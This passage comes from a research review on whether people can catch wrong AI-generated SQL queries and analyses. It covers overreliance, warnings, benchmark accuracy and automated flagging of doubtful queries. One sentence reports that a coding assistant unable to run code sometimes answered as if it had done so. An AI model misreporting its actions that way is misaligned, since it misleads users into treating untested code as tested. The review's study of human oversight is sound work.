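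Participants also raised false alarms. One thought that a model's test data should outnumber its training data, the reverse of normal practice. The study gives no false alarm rate because every analysis participants saw had flaws.

### The pricing task

Virk and Liu then tried two changes to the descriptions. They laid out the method in separate steps with headings, and they added two alternatives to each step in case people accepted the AI's decisions because they couldn't imagine any others. Eighteen new participants read four analyses with steps only and four with steps and alternatives.

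The steps made a large difference to only one flaw, the single price of $1,000:

| Description | Noticed that the analysis tested only one price |
|---|---|
| Ordinary paragraphs | 5 of 10 |
| Steps | 8 of 9 |
| Steps with alternatives | 4 of 9 |

The steps probably helped because the flaw is easy to see once a reader finds the relevant sentence, which gives one number where the task gives a range. That number is easy to overlook in a paragraph about modelling, and the alternatives may have hidden it again among technical text.

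These samples are tiny, though. If the format made no difference, a gap as large as the one between 8 of 9 and either other result would occur by chance about one time in seven. The first survey also used different people and different AI responses.

Across all the flaws, the alternatives had mixed effects. On four of the eight tasks, people who saw them found by far the most flaws, but those flaws were mostly unrelated to the alternatives. Perhaps seeing any alternative reminded people that the AI had made a choice. On three other tasks, including pricing, people did better with the steps alone. Two participants complained that the alternatives were too technical. Virk and Liu regard these results as early evidence.

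Many of the flaws were also debatable choices of method. For the task about the best settings, the AI kept each factor, such as advertising, within its past range. Virk and Liu count this as a flaw because a company could obviously spend more than before, and they wonder why every participant missed it. But many analysts would defend the AI's choice, because the task had asked for "reasonable ranges" and a model's predictions become unreliable outside the data it learned from.

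The pricing task and the task about growth over several weeks are closer to the problem of checking a query, because the analysis answered a different question from the one in the task. Most of the other examples answered the right question badly, and a person could miss that kind of flaw while still understanding what the program did. The survey is therefore better evidence about whether business users can supervise an AI analyst than about whether they can tell when a query doesn't match what they meant.

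### Why people miss what isn't there

Virk and Liu noticed that participants objected more often to something the analysis did than to something it left out. For example, in the task on predicting sales, nobody named the factors that the AI should have added. Decades earlier, the students in Panko's inspection experiment had also caught omissions much less often than slips or errors of logic, according to *Revisiting the Panko-Halverson Taxonomy of Spreadsheet Errors* (2008).

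Neither experiment tested the cause, but a plausible one is that readers can compare an explicit mistake with the request or with what they know. For example, "The model was tested at $1,000" conflicts with "$800 to $1,200". When something is omitted, readers have to recall the missing item themselves, without knowing how many items might be missing or when they have looked long enough.

A faithful description does not solve this. If the program ignores holidays, the description correctly contains nothing about holidays.

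People seem more likely to notice that something is missing if it is written down somewhere. Most of the programmers who judged assertions noticed the missing condition on integers, which the function's description included. The professionals in Bishop and McDaid's experiment corrected 85% of the violations of company rules, and their instructions gave them rules to check against. This doesn't always work, as the limit of 70,000 shows, but a user can at least look for each part of their request in the steps.

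That method can't find something the request left out. The task about peaks in sales did not mention holidays, so a reader could check the analysis against every word of the task and still approve one that ignores holidays. They would have to think of holidays themselves, which is easier before reading a fluent explanation that doesn't mention them.

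## Why people accept wrong queries, and what makes them look harder

People overtrust a system when they accept its output more often than its accuracy warrants. Researchers suspect several causes: seeing an answer before thinking about the question, the mere presence of an explanation, fluent wording, signs of confidence, and the effort of checking. They have mostly studied these with trivia questions, logic puzzles and pictures, so the percentages won't carry over directly to queries, but the results can help explain why people accept wrong ones.

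### Seeing an answer before forming an expectation

A wrong suggestion can be worse than none. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) asked tutors and paid online participants to make decisions about tutoring, with or without AI suggestions. On questions where the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestions made significantly more mistakes than people who saw none. When the AI gave its answer without reasoning, tutors were wrong on 66% of these questions and the online participants on 76%.

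AI advice also makes people less willing to admit that they don't know. In one experiment from *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people who could ask an AI for advice said "I don't know" 16 percentage points less often than people who couldn't. They also answered correctly 18 points less often, yet were much more confident. Someone checking a query should often say "I don't know", because that is a good reason to ask a colleague.

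Forming an opinion first only partly protects people against wrong advice. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) reanalysed more than 41,000 human judgements from ten datasets, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and recognising deepfakes. Most of the advice did not come from language models. When advice contradicted their own judgement, people kept their judgement 80% of the time if the advice was wrong, but also 66% of the time if it was right.

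Those two rates give a d' of about 0.43, close to the 0.47 for the students who judged query results. People who already have a view mostly keep it, whether or not the advice is better. Judging from the published shares, the person had already made the same mistake in roughly four out of ten cases where the AI was wrong, so the advice gave them no reason to doubt.

### Explanations and signs of certainty

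Bansal and colleagues (2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested this with answers written by models that were current at the time. Their 308 participants answered hard yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. A fictional assistant called Theta gave them a right or wrong answer, with or without an explanation and with or without links to sources.

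| What came with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21.8% | 32.8% |
| An explanation | 17.2% | 21.8% |
| Links to sources | 31.8% | 26.6% |
| Both | 23.1% | 20.1% |

The catch rates are low because Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people get wrong on their own, so the effect of explanations on the rates is more informative than the rates themselves. An explanation lowered the false alarm rate by 11 points, but people also caught fewer of the wrong answers. They also asked fewer questions. When Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation, 65% of participants wanted to ask something else, compared with 28% when it gave an explanation.

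Links to sources improved both rates, although participants clicked on them in only about a quarter of cases. Database queries have no obvious equivalent, because their source is the data, and the results of a wrong query still match the data.

People paid some attention to the content of the explanations. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, more than two thirds of South Americans supposedly lived in Brazil, but the populations given were 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America. Participants accepted these three explanations less often than the others. Kim and colleagues had not introduced the contradictions deliberately, so the three questions may also have differed from the rest in other ways.

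The effect of fluent wording is harder to isolate. Kim and colleagues suggest that people may use fluency as a shortcut for judging an explanation, but they compared fluent explanations with no explanation. A direct test would present the same content in polished and clumsy English. There is some reason to worry about polish. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which training on human ratings made a model's answers more convincing but not more correct.

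The effect of showing a confidence score is also uncertain, because Rai and colleagues showed one to all of their students and so had no comparison group. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) tested a related signal on 240 people who judged the prices of used cars. Their AI combined an assessment based on photos with one based on technical specifications. Some participants saw only the combined advice, while others also saw the two assessments behind it.

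The advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the two assessments agreed, so agreement gave no information about its accuracy. Participants still followed the advice more often when they saw the assessments agree. A message such as "five out of five attempts gave this result" would probably reassure database users in the same way. Venkat and Anjali found that such agreement is informative for queries, but it would reassure people just as much when the model has misread the question all five times.

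### What people check when nobody asks them to

Participants in experiments at least know that they are supposed to judge something. For O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026), in *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, researchers who write code described a recent task they had done with AI and how they decided whether the output was acceptable. Most worked at American universities, and their median programming experience was six years. These are some of the checks in the 506 usable accounts:

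| Check | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Ran the code | 52.8% |
| Inspected the output | 22.5% |
| Read the code | 19.4% |
| Looked at a plot or other visual result | 16.2% |
| Compared the result with a known one | 7.5% |
| Asked the AI to explain the code | 2.8% |
| Used a set of automated tests | 2.8% |
| Asked a colleague or supervisor | 2.0% |

The real shares may be higher, because the table counts only checks that people mentioned. For example, someone who described looking at a plot must also have run the code. Still, every plausible wrong query passes the most common check. Running the code may even make people trust a wrong query more. The study of misconceptions cites older research on spreadsheets, in which simply seeing a sheet produce values made people more confident in it.

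The researchers' confidence in their evaluation was not reliably related to the checks they reported. It was more closely related to their confidence in the tool and in their own ability to do the task. Less experienced programmers trusted the AI more than themselves, while experienced ones trusted themselves more.

Few of these researchers reported asking the AI to explain its code, and some of those who did also used other checks. But O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues cite studies in which some programmers used no other check. Asking for an explanation is a weak check because the explanation can mislead in the same ways as a model's description of a query.

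Users may also believe that the software has checked more than it has. O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues examined 11,429 conversations about Python from 2023 and 2024 with an assistant that could neither open web pages nor run code. In 450 of them, the user asked for something the assistant could not do, though some users may only have been experimenting. The assistant refused outright in only a minority of these conversations and sometimes responded as if it had done what the user wanted. A user who thinks that the assistant has run the code may consider it tested. Many assistants can run code today, but that makes it harder to know whether a particular one has done so.

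### Warnings, highlighting and withheld answers

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) tested three ways to get people to check a model's advice. The 400 participants answered two hard logic questions from an American law school admission test, read advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. Half of the advice was wrong. One group received plain advice, and a second received the same advice with a reminder to verify it. A third saw the words where the model's uncertainty was highest marked in colour. The fourth got the argument without the final answer and had to work out which option it supported.

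The table covers only cases in which the advice differed from the participant's first answer. The values of d' follow from the two percentages.

| Advice | Wrong advice rejected | Right advice rejected | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 44% | 34% | 0.26 |
| With a reminder to verify it | 56% | 29% | 0.70 |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 62% | 48% | 0.36 |
| Without the final answer | 63% | 42% | 0.53 |

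Bo and colleagues found that highlighting raised the catch rate by 18 points but also raised false alarms by 14 points, so most of the effect probably came from greater suspicion. Neither the rise in false alarms nor the improvement in the paper's combined measure of the two rates was statistically significant. Withholding the answer had a somewhat better balance. Only the reminder improved both rates, and only its combined score was significantly better than that of plain advice (p = 0.04).

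A one-line reminder would be easy to add, but the evidence that it helps comes from two questions. When the same participants estimated the number of beans in a jar, the reminder did not significantly improve the combined measure. Bo and colleagues also warn that people may learn to ignore a message that appears under every answer.

Withholding the final figure in the bean task made people less likely to move towards the advice, whether it was good or bad. The share who didn't move towards bad advice rose from 15% to 43%, and the share who didn't move towards good advice rose from 9% to 33%. Many may have decided that the calculation wasn't worth the trouble. Relative to the time spent on their first estimate, people who weren't given the figure spent nearly twice as long on the advice as those given plain advice.

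Participants rated the advice less helpful with any of the three remedies. Those who saw highlighting also found the advice less accurate and felt less confident because of it. On the logic questions, participants' confidence rose more when they made the wrong decision about following the advice than when they made the right one.

Other experiments on warnings have produced conflicting results. In *Enhancing Critical Thinking with AI* (2025), participants answered questions using AI responses, some of which contained invented facts. When a response had a low level of invented content, 64% of answers were right without a warning, 81% with a standard warning, and 89% with a warning tailored to the response. When the response was sound, accuracy was between 97% and 100% in all three groups, so the warnings caused hardly any false alarms. But software can tailor a warning only if it can identify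 what might be wrong, and it may be unable to do that when a wrong query looks plausible.

General warnings have less consistent effects. In *Fakes of Varying Shades*, Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) showed 419 people true answers and answers with small or large fabrications. A warning that responses might be inaccurate slightly lowered ratings of the fabricated answers without significantly lowering those of the true ones. In contrast, in *Trustworthiness Evaluations of Search Results* (2023), a warning about the reputation of sources lowered trust in accurate results but had no effect on trust in false ones, which people already distrusted.

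Highlighting can mark a doubtful column name in a query but not a missing condition, because there is no text to highlight. The model's probabilities can also be misleading, as the confidence scores above 95% for wrong queries showed. According to O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, highlighting code by these probabilities did not change what programmers did in an earlier experiment. *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2023) describes interviews in which programmers who saw uncertain code underlined also asked for alternatives and for the reason the AI was unsure.

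### Making people think first

Buçinca and colleagues popularised a more forceful approach in 2021, when they tested "cognitive forcing functions", design features that make people think before they accept an answer, for example by making them wait for the AI's explanation. People accepted fewer wrong suggestions but also fewer correct ones. People performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least.

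Later work has not removed these drawbacks. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) calls the trade-off between better decisions and user frustration a central problem for such designs. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites research in which forcing people to engage made them defer to the computer more, and mentions doctors who grew tired of alerts.

In a milder version, people predict the answer before they see it. All participants in the experiment by Bo and colleagues answered each question first, and with plain advice they still accepted more than half of the wrong advice that contradicted their answers. Answering first clearly wasn't enough, but the experiment can't show how much it helped because every group did it.

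People usually ask a question because they don't know the answer, so it is hard for them to predict a query's result. Even with a good guess, like the safety officer's, they can catch only results that are far off. It might work better to ask them about the form of the answer, such as whether the list should include singers who have given no concerts, or whether the same first name can appear twice. People can answer these questions without knowing the data, but somebody has to think of asking them.

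Berger and colleagues propose that the person and the AI should each decide without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, their answer stands. Otherwise, a second person who also hasn't seen the AI's advice breaks the tie. Across the ten datasets, this would have raised accuracy by about 4.5 percentage points compared with giving people the advice directly.

However, the gain came entirely from fewer false alarms. Compared with ordinary advice, the final decision was right 10 points more often when the AI was right, but 12 points less often when the AI was wrong, so the method caught fewer errors. It was still more accurate overall because the AI was right 77% of the time. It also needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases. A non-expert can't write a query independently, but they could work out the answer on a small example before seeing what the query returns.

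Showing people two competing answers didn't make them doubt in the used-car experiment. Participants who could see that the photos and the specifications pointed to different prices made much the same decisions as participants who couldn't. Mishra and colleagues recommend telling people what such a conflict means for the reliability of the advice.

A conflict between two readings of a question is more promising, because the person who asked can often settle it. A car buyer may not know whether to believe the photos or the specifications, but someone who asks for a list of employees can usually say who belongs on it. APEL relies on this ability. It is less clear whether people would choose as well between two readings described in words, since they would have to imagine the disputed cases themselves.

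### When an explanation makes checking easier

Most of these remedies try to make people put in more effort. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that designers should reduce the effort checking takes instead. In their account, people weigh that effort against what they gain by being right, and explanations failed to reduce overtrust in earlier experiments because checking them took about as much work as doing the task alone. If so, explanations should reduce overtrust when they make checking much easier.

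They tested this in five studies with 731 participants, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. An AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Its explanation was a line drawn through the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the line went through a wall.

Without explanations, people accepted more wrong suggestions on medium mazes than on small ones. The explanatory line made no detectable difference on either size, but on the largest mazes, 50 squares wide, people who saw it accepted fewer wrong suggestions. Their overall accuracy on these mazes was also higher, so they weren't just rejecting more suggestions, right and wrong alike.

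The form of the explanation also mattered. When the AI gave the same path in words ("left, up, right, up"), people accepted as many wrong suggestions as they did without an explanation. In another version, the line turned blue after it crossed a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong suggestion. Only 15 people saw this version, but it suggests that people can avoid overtrusting the AI when its mistakes are obvious.

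People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when solving a maze correctly earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, however, higher stakes didn't significantly change how much accuracy people lost through AI advice (about 18 points without them and 16 with them, p = 0.58), although people's confidence rose less. The results may differ because anyone can solve a maze by trying hard enough, but trying harder doesn't help people who lack a fact they need, such as what a percent sign means in SQL.

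An explanation of a query partly meets the condition that Vasconcelos and colleagues set. For a person who can't write SQL, reading a few English sentences is easier than working out the answer by going through the tables by hand. But reading an explanation is only part of checking it. In a maze, by contrast, anyone who follows the drawn line to the end has checked the whole answer, and every mistake is visible as a line through a wall.

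Some query errors are almost as easy to see, such as "January" where the question has "first quarter". But an explanation doesn't make it easier to think of a condition that the query leaves out.

English steps also resemble the written directions more than the drawn line, because readers have to work out for themselves how each step relates to the tables. This may be one reason the steps didn't help the students in the experiment by Rai and colleagues. SQLucid comes closer to the drawn line, since it shows the rows after each step.

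A small example database meets the condition best because people can check the whole answer, but it must contain the case on which the query fails. Even so, APEL's paid participants needed several minutes per question, while someone who needs a number for a meeting can accept the query in a second.

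## How much human checking lowers the rate of wrong answers

If an organisation releases an answer only after someone has read an explanation of the query and accepted it, some of the released answers will still be wrong. The number depends on how often the parser makes mistakes as well as what share of them the person catches, so the catch rate alone isn't enough to judge how far to trust a checked answer.

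### From a catch rate to an error rate

As before, *p* is the parser's accuracy, *C* the catch rate and *F* the false alarm rate. A wrong query gets through if the parser writes one and the checker misses it, which happens in (1 − *p*)(1 − *C*) of all cases. A correct query gets through in *p*(1 − *F*) of all cases. Therefore

wrong share of accepted queries = (1 − *p*)(1 − *C*) / [(1 − *p*)(1 − *C*) + *p*(1 − *F*)]

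Take a parser that is right 90% of the time and a checker with the average rates of the students in the experiment by Rai and colleagues (a catch rate of 47.66% and a false alarm rate of 29.84%). Out of 10,000 queries:

| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 9,000 correct queries | 6,314 | 2,686 |
| 1,000 wrong queries | 523 | 477 |

About 7.7% of the queries the checker accepts are wrong, compared with 10% without checking. But the checker also rejects about 30% of the correct queries.

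This is only an illustration, because the students judged an older parser that was right 57% of the time, and their rates may not carry over to a better one.

The benefit also depends on what happens to the rejected queries. If an expert rewrote all of them correctly, only 5.2% of all answers would be wrong. But the expert would receive nearly a third of the queries, and about 85% of those were already correct.

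The formula is simpler in terms of odds. Before checking, the odds that a query is wrong are 1 to 9. Checking multiplies those odds by (1 − *C*)/(1 − *F*), which is about 0.75 for these students, however good the parser is. An error rate of 20% would therefore fall to about 16%, and one of 5% to about 3.8%.

If two independent checkers must both accept a query, each acceptance lowers the odds that it is wrong, and about 5.8% of the accepted queries are wrong. Together, the checkers also reject about half of the correct queries. Getting the error rate among accepted queries below 1% would take nine such checkers, who would together reject 96% of the correct ones.

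A single checker with the same false alarm rate could lower the rate of wrong answers to 1% by catching about 94% of the wrong queries. That would require a d' of just over 2, compared with 0.47 for the students.

### How accurate parsers are in 2026

An accuracy of 90% would be higher than Google reports for any of three models on BIRD: 80.04% for its own Gemini-SQL2, about 72.8% for a version of GPT-5.5 and about 70.9% for Claude Opus 4.6, according to The Decoder's *Google Research's Gemini-SQL2 tops text-to-SQL benchmarks by a wide margin*. The Gemini-SQL2 figure is slightly below the 81.67% in the survey by Dave and colleagues. BIRD's *A Big Bench for Large-Scale Database Grounded Text-to-SQLs* gives 92.96% for a group of data engineers and database students.

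These scores count an answer as right only if it matches the result of the reference query, which can badly understate how often a parser does what the user asked. Pei and colleagues scored GPT-5 at 55.74% by matching and 88.93% by their own measure, in which a language model judges whether the query answers the question. A smaller system trained specifically for SQL scored 71.52% and 78.27%, so it was better than GPT-5 by matching but worse by their measure. Pei and colleagues think that such training teaches a model a benchmark's conventions, which helps it match the reference.

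Grading by a language model isn't a reliable standard either. Venkat and Anjali used two versions of their automatic grader on the same run of GPT-5.1 on the BIRD benchmark, and GPT-5.1's measured accuracy was 72.9% with one and 82.6% with the other.

The reference queries contain many errors too. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* reports faults in 52.8% of the examples in BIRD Mini-Dev, a selection of 498 questions. One question is about enrolment in grades 1 to 12, but its reference query uses a column that also includes kindergarten. The 52.8% figure includes ambiguous questions, which partly explains why other estimates are lower. Venkat and Anjali's grader marked 10.5% of BIRD's reference answers as wrong.

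Such faults also affect the rankings. After the auditors corrected a sample of 100 BIRD questions, the score of a system called CHESS rose from 62% to 81%, moving it from seventh place to first among 16 systems.

Results on company data vary far more. Spider 2.0-Snow, a benchmark from XLANG Lab, uses large databases like those companies run. The best score on the lab's leaderboard was 90.31% in May 2026. That score is hard to interpret because the audit found faults in 62.8% of the 121 examples with public reference queries. The benchmark's team revised the queries in October 2025, after the auditors had copied them.

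Accuracy is much lower on other benchmarks. In *EntSQL*, Liao, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested eight systems on 1,066 questions based on real business questions in areas such as finance and human resources. Nearly all of the questions depend on internal rules that appear in neither the question nor the schema. The best system, a coding agent, got 6.8% right without the company's documents, 15.9% with them, and 21.4% when experts picked out the relevant rules for it. *NIFT-SQL* (2026) reports a best result of 10.8% for agents using GPT-5.2 on BEAVER, a benchmark from real company data warehouses.

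An accuracy of 90% is plausible for ordinary questions about a tidy database, but far too high for questions that depend on a company's own rules. If a system gets only 21.4% of queries right, about 73% of the queries accepted by a checker as good as the students would still be wrong. People would need an expert to use such a system, however good its explanations are.

### When wrong queries are rare

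More than four in ten of the results the students saw were wrong. With a parser that is right 90% of the time, only one in ten would be wrong. People tend to miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect.

Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner showed in *Nature* in 2005 that people miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. Their participants searched cluttered pictures for tools. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

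In further experiments, published in 2007, Wolfe and colleagues found that when targets were rare, people were more likely to say there was no target, but no worse at telling pictures with a target from pictures without one. In signal detection terms, their criterion shifted but their sensitivity (d') stayed the same.

With the same shift, people checking queries would hardly improve on the parser. Suppose the students became less strict because errors were rare, and the share of correct queries they rejected fell from 30% to 10%. With a d' of 0.47, the share of wrong queries they caught would fall to about 21%, and 8.9% of the queries they accepted would be wrong instead of 7.7%.

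Nobody seems to have varied the share of wrong AI-generated queries to test whether people miss more of them when they are rare. In the SQLucid experiments, about half of the first queries were wrong, as were half of the postconditions that Kaufman and colleagues showed to programmers. The published catch rates are therefore probably higher than the same people would achieve at work. It is hard to say how much higher, because reading a query's explanation is slower and more deliberate than looking for a hammer in a picture.

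Wolfe and colleagues found that short practice periods helped. In these periods, targets were common and participants learned whether each answer was right. This kept them stricter afterwards, when targets were rare. A company could copy this by occasionally giving its staff a batch of queries with known errors.

### Why the remaining errors may be the hardest to see

A parser that tests its own queries can repair the ones that crash or return an empty list, which are also the ones people notice most easily. The remaining errors would then be harder to catch on average, even if people were as good at checking as before.

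Two of the catch rates from Koops's experiment show how this could work. Participants caught 85% of one obvious error, a missing column, but only 36% of a less obvious one, a count of all dogs instead of the untreated ones. Imagine a parser that makes 50 errors of each kind, and a better one that makes 10 obvious errors and 40 less obvious ones:

| | Errors | Caught | Missed | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
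| Older parser | 100 | 60.5 | 39.5 | 60.5% |
| Better parser | 50 | 22.9 | 27.1 | 45.8% |

The better parser makes half as many errors, but the number that people miss falls by less than a third.

Venkat and Anjali found that their automatic check caught planted errors more often than real ones. They altered correct answers by planting errors such as a nonexistent table or a wrong time period. Using its original score, their system withheld between 70% and 100% of the altered answers, depending on the kind of error, although it would have withheld more than a third of them even without the change. It withheld only 43.7% of the wrong answers that GPT-5.1 had actually produced on BIRD. Experiments that plant errors for people to find may similarly overstate how often people catch real ones.

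There is some evidence on the other side. In the analysis by Ning and colleagues, a parser based on GPT-4 made fewer errors than older parsers, but the proportions of each type were much the same. Still, some errors are much easier to notice than others of the same type. A condition on the wrong column might return an average age of 900, which is obviously wrong, or 31, which looks plausible.

### Two people reading the same explanation

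The 5.8% figure for two checkers assumes that they miss errors independently. They probably don't, especially if both read the same explanation. Suppose the software describes the faulty cat-and-dog query as "students who have both a cat and a dog". Both readers will accept it because the description matches the question. Even if the description is accurate, they have to think of two students with the same first name to notice the error, and the text doesn't help them do that.

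Two checkers' misses are not independent when some errors are harder to see than others. Suppose that people catch 85% of half of the wrong queries and 10% of the rest. Their average catch rate is 47.5%, almost the same as the students'. Two independent checkers with that rate would both miss about 28% of the wrong queries, but these two would both miss about 42%, because 90% of the hard errors that get past one person also get past the other.

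A second checker can then even raise the share of accepted queries that are wrong. If the two people reject correct queries independently of each other, about 8.6% of the queries that both accept are wrong, compared with 7.7% for one checker, because the second person rejects many more correct queries but few more wrong ones. In practice, people probably also reject the same correct queries, in which case a second checker changes little.

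In Panko's spreadsheet experiment, students working alone caught 63% of the errors, and groups of three caught 83%. If the three students' misses had been independent, the groups would have caught about 95%.

A second checker should therefore see something different from the first. One could read the explanation while the other works out the answer on a small example. Zhong and colleagues used small examples in their study, and pooling several students' choices helped. A condition that one checker overlooks in the explanation may be obvious to the other in the example.

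### Software that picks out doubtful queries

If people can't check every query carefully, software might choose which ones they check. Shukla, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *TraceSQL*, built a checker for this that uses 67 features of a question and its query. Some features come from language models, such as a judgement of whether the question is ambiguous. Others are simple facts about the SQL, such as whether it counts something. A small statistical model, trained on 2,000 queries known to be right or wrong, uses the features to estimate whether the query is correct.

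TraceSQL correctly judged 62.46% of 1,521 generated queries for BIRD databases. About 57.3% of the queries were correct, so accepting them all would have scored almost as well. GradeSQL-7B, a language model trained for the same task, scored 57.46%, no better than accepting every query.

The published results for each database imply that TraceSQL caught 59% of the wrong queries and wrongly flagged 35% of the correct ones. Its d' is about 0.6, not far above the students' 0.47. It also rejected about 40% of BIRD's own reference queries, but some of those rejections were correct because many of the reference queries contain errors.

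TraceSQL helps reviewers by letting them trace a verdict back to particular features. But three of the strongest features were whether the SQL removes duplicates, limits the number of rows, or calculates a total or similar summary. These may indicate which kinds of query tend to go wrong, but they don't identify the error in the query being reviewed.

Agreement between several attempts at the same question works better. Venkat and Anjali's simplest rule lets an answer pass without a warning if at least four of GPT-5.1's five results agree. They also asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from a different company, to answer each Spider question once. The percentages below follow from their published counts and those for TraceSQL:

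| Reason to flag an answer | Benchmark | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged | Error rate before | Error rate among unflagged answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than four of five attempts agree | Spider | 45% | 7% | 7.4% | 4.5% |
| Fewer than four of five attempts agree | BIRD | 57% | 17% | 17.5% | 9.9% |
| The other company's model gets a different result | Spider | about 72% | about 24% | 7.4% | about 3% |
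| TraceSQL estimates a chance below 50% that the query is correct | BIRD | 59% | 35% | 43% | 32% |

The second model probably does so well because it misreads questions in different ways from the first, whereas five attempts by one model can share the same misreading. Two people who read the same explanation have the same problem. But the test was an afterthought and covered only one benchmark. Venkat and Anjali also founded the company that sells the system, and the labels in their study come from a language model.

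A filter of this kind makes better use of reviewers' time. The agreement rule flagged 94 of the 983 Spider answers, and about a third of those 94 were wrong. Reviewers who saw only the flagged answers would see errors about as often as participants in experiments do, which should reduce the prevalence effect.

Even weak checkers can be useful if software sends them the right queries. If reviewers with the students' rates checked only these 94 answers and the rest passed automatically, about 6.0% of the accepted answers would be wrong, and the reviewers would reject 2% of the correct ones. If they checked all 983, the error rate would fall slightly, to about 5.7%, but they would reject 30% of the correct answers.

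The other 889 answers contain 40 errors, which the reviewers would never see. In each of these cases, at least four of the five attempts agreed on the wrong answer. Even if an expert corrected every flagged answer, about 4% of all the answers would still be wrong.

More automatic checks did not help much with wrong answers that passed the agreement test. On Spider, a rule that added several checks to the test removed 157 correct answers from the passing group and only nine wrong ones. The rule attached a warning to those nine but did not withhold any of them.

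### Definitions that are not in the database

Venkat and Anjali describe a government organisation that keeps records of hazardous materials. Someone asked its system how much water the organisation had used. The system added up the weight of stored products that contain water. But the organisation counts water as used when it hands out products that contain it, and the data on those products is in different tables.

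All the usual checks could pass here. The tables exist, the joins work, every number comes from the data, and five attempts may well agree. A faithful explanation would mention stored products, but to spot the error a reader would have to know that the organisation counts usage differently.

People can use such a rule once they have it, as the experts in *EntSQL* showed. On a sample of 212 questions, Liao and colleagues compared the SQL that experts wrote with that of the coding agent:

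| Available information | Experts | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Question and schema | 33.5% | 6.1% |
| With the company's documents | 46.2% | 14.6% |
| With the relevant rules picked out | 84.0% | 20.3% |

Even the experts got fewer than half of the questions right when they had to find the rules in documents of several thousand words. They were writing SQL, not checking it, but a checker without the relevant rule at hand would face the same difficulty.

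Venkat and Anjali suggest recording expert-approved definitions and having software check each query against them. For example, the software could block any answer about usage that comes from the storage tables. They have not tested whether the errors this catches outnumber the false alarms. Somebody would still have to decide what "used" means, but they could do so once, in ordinary language, without reading a query.
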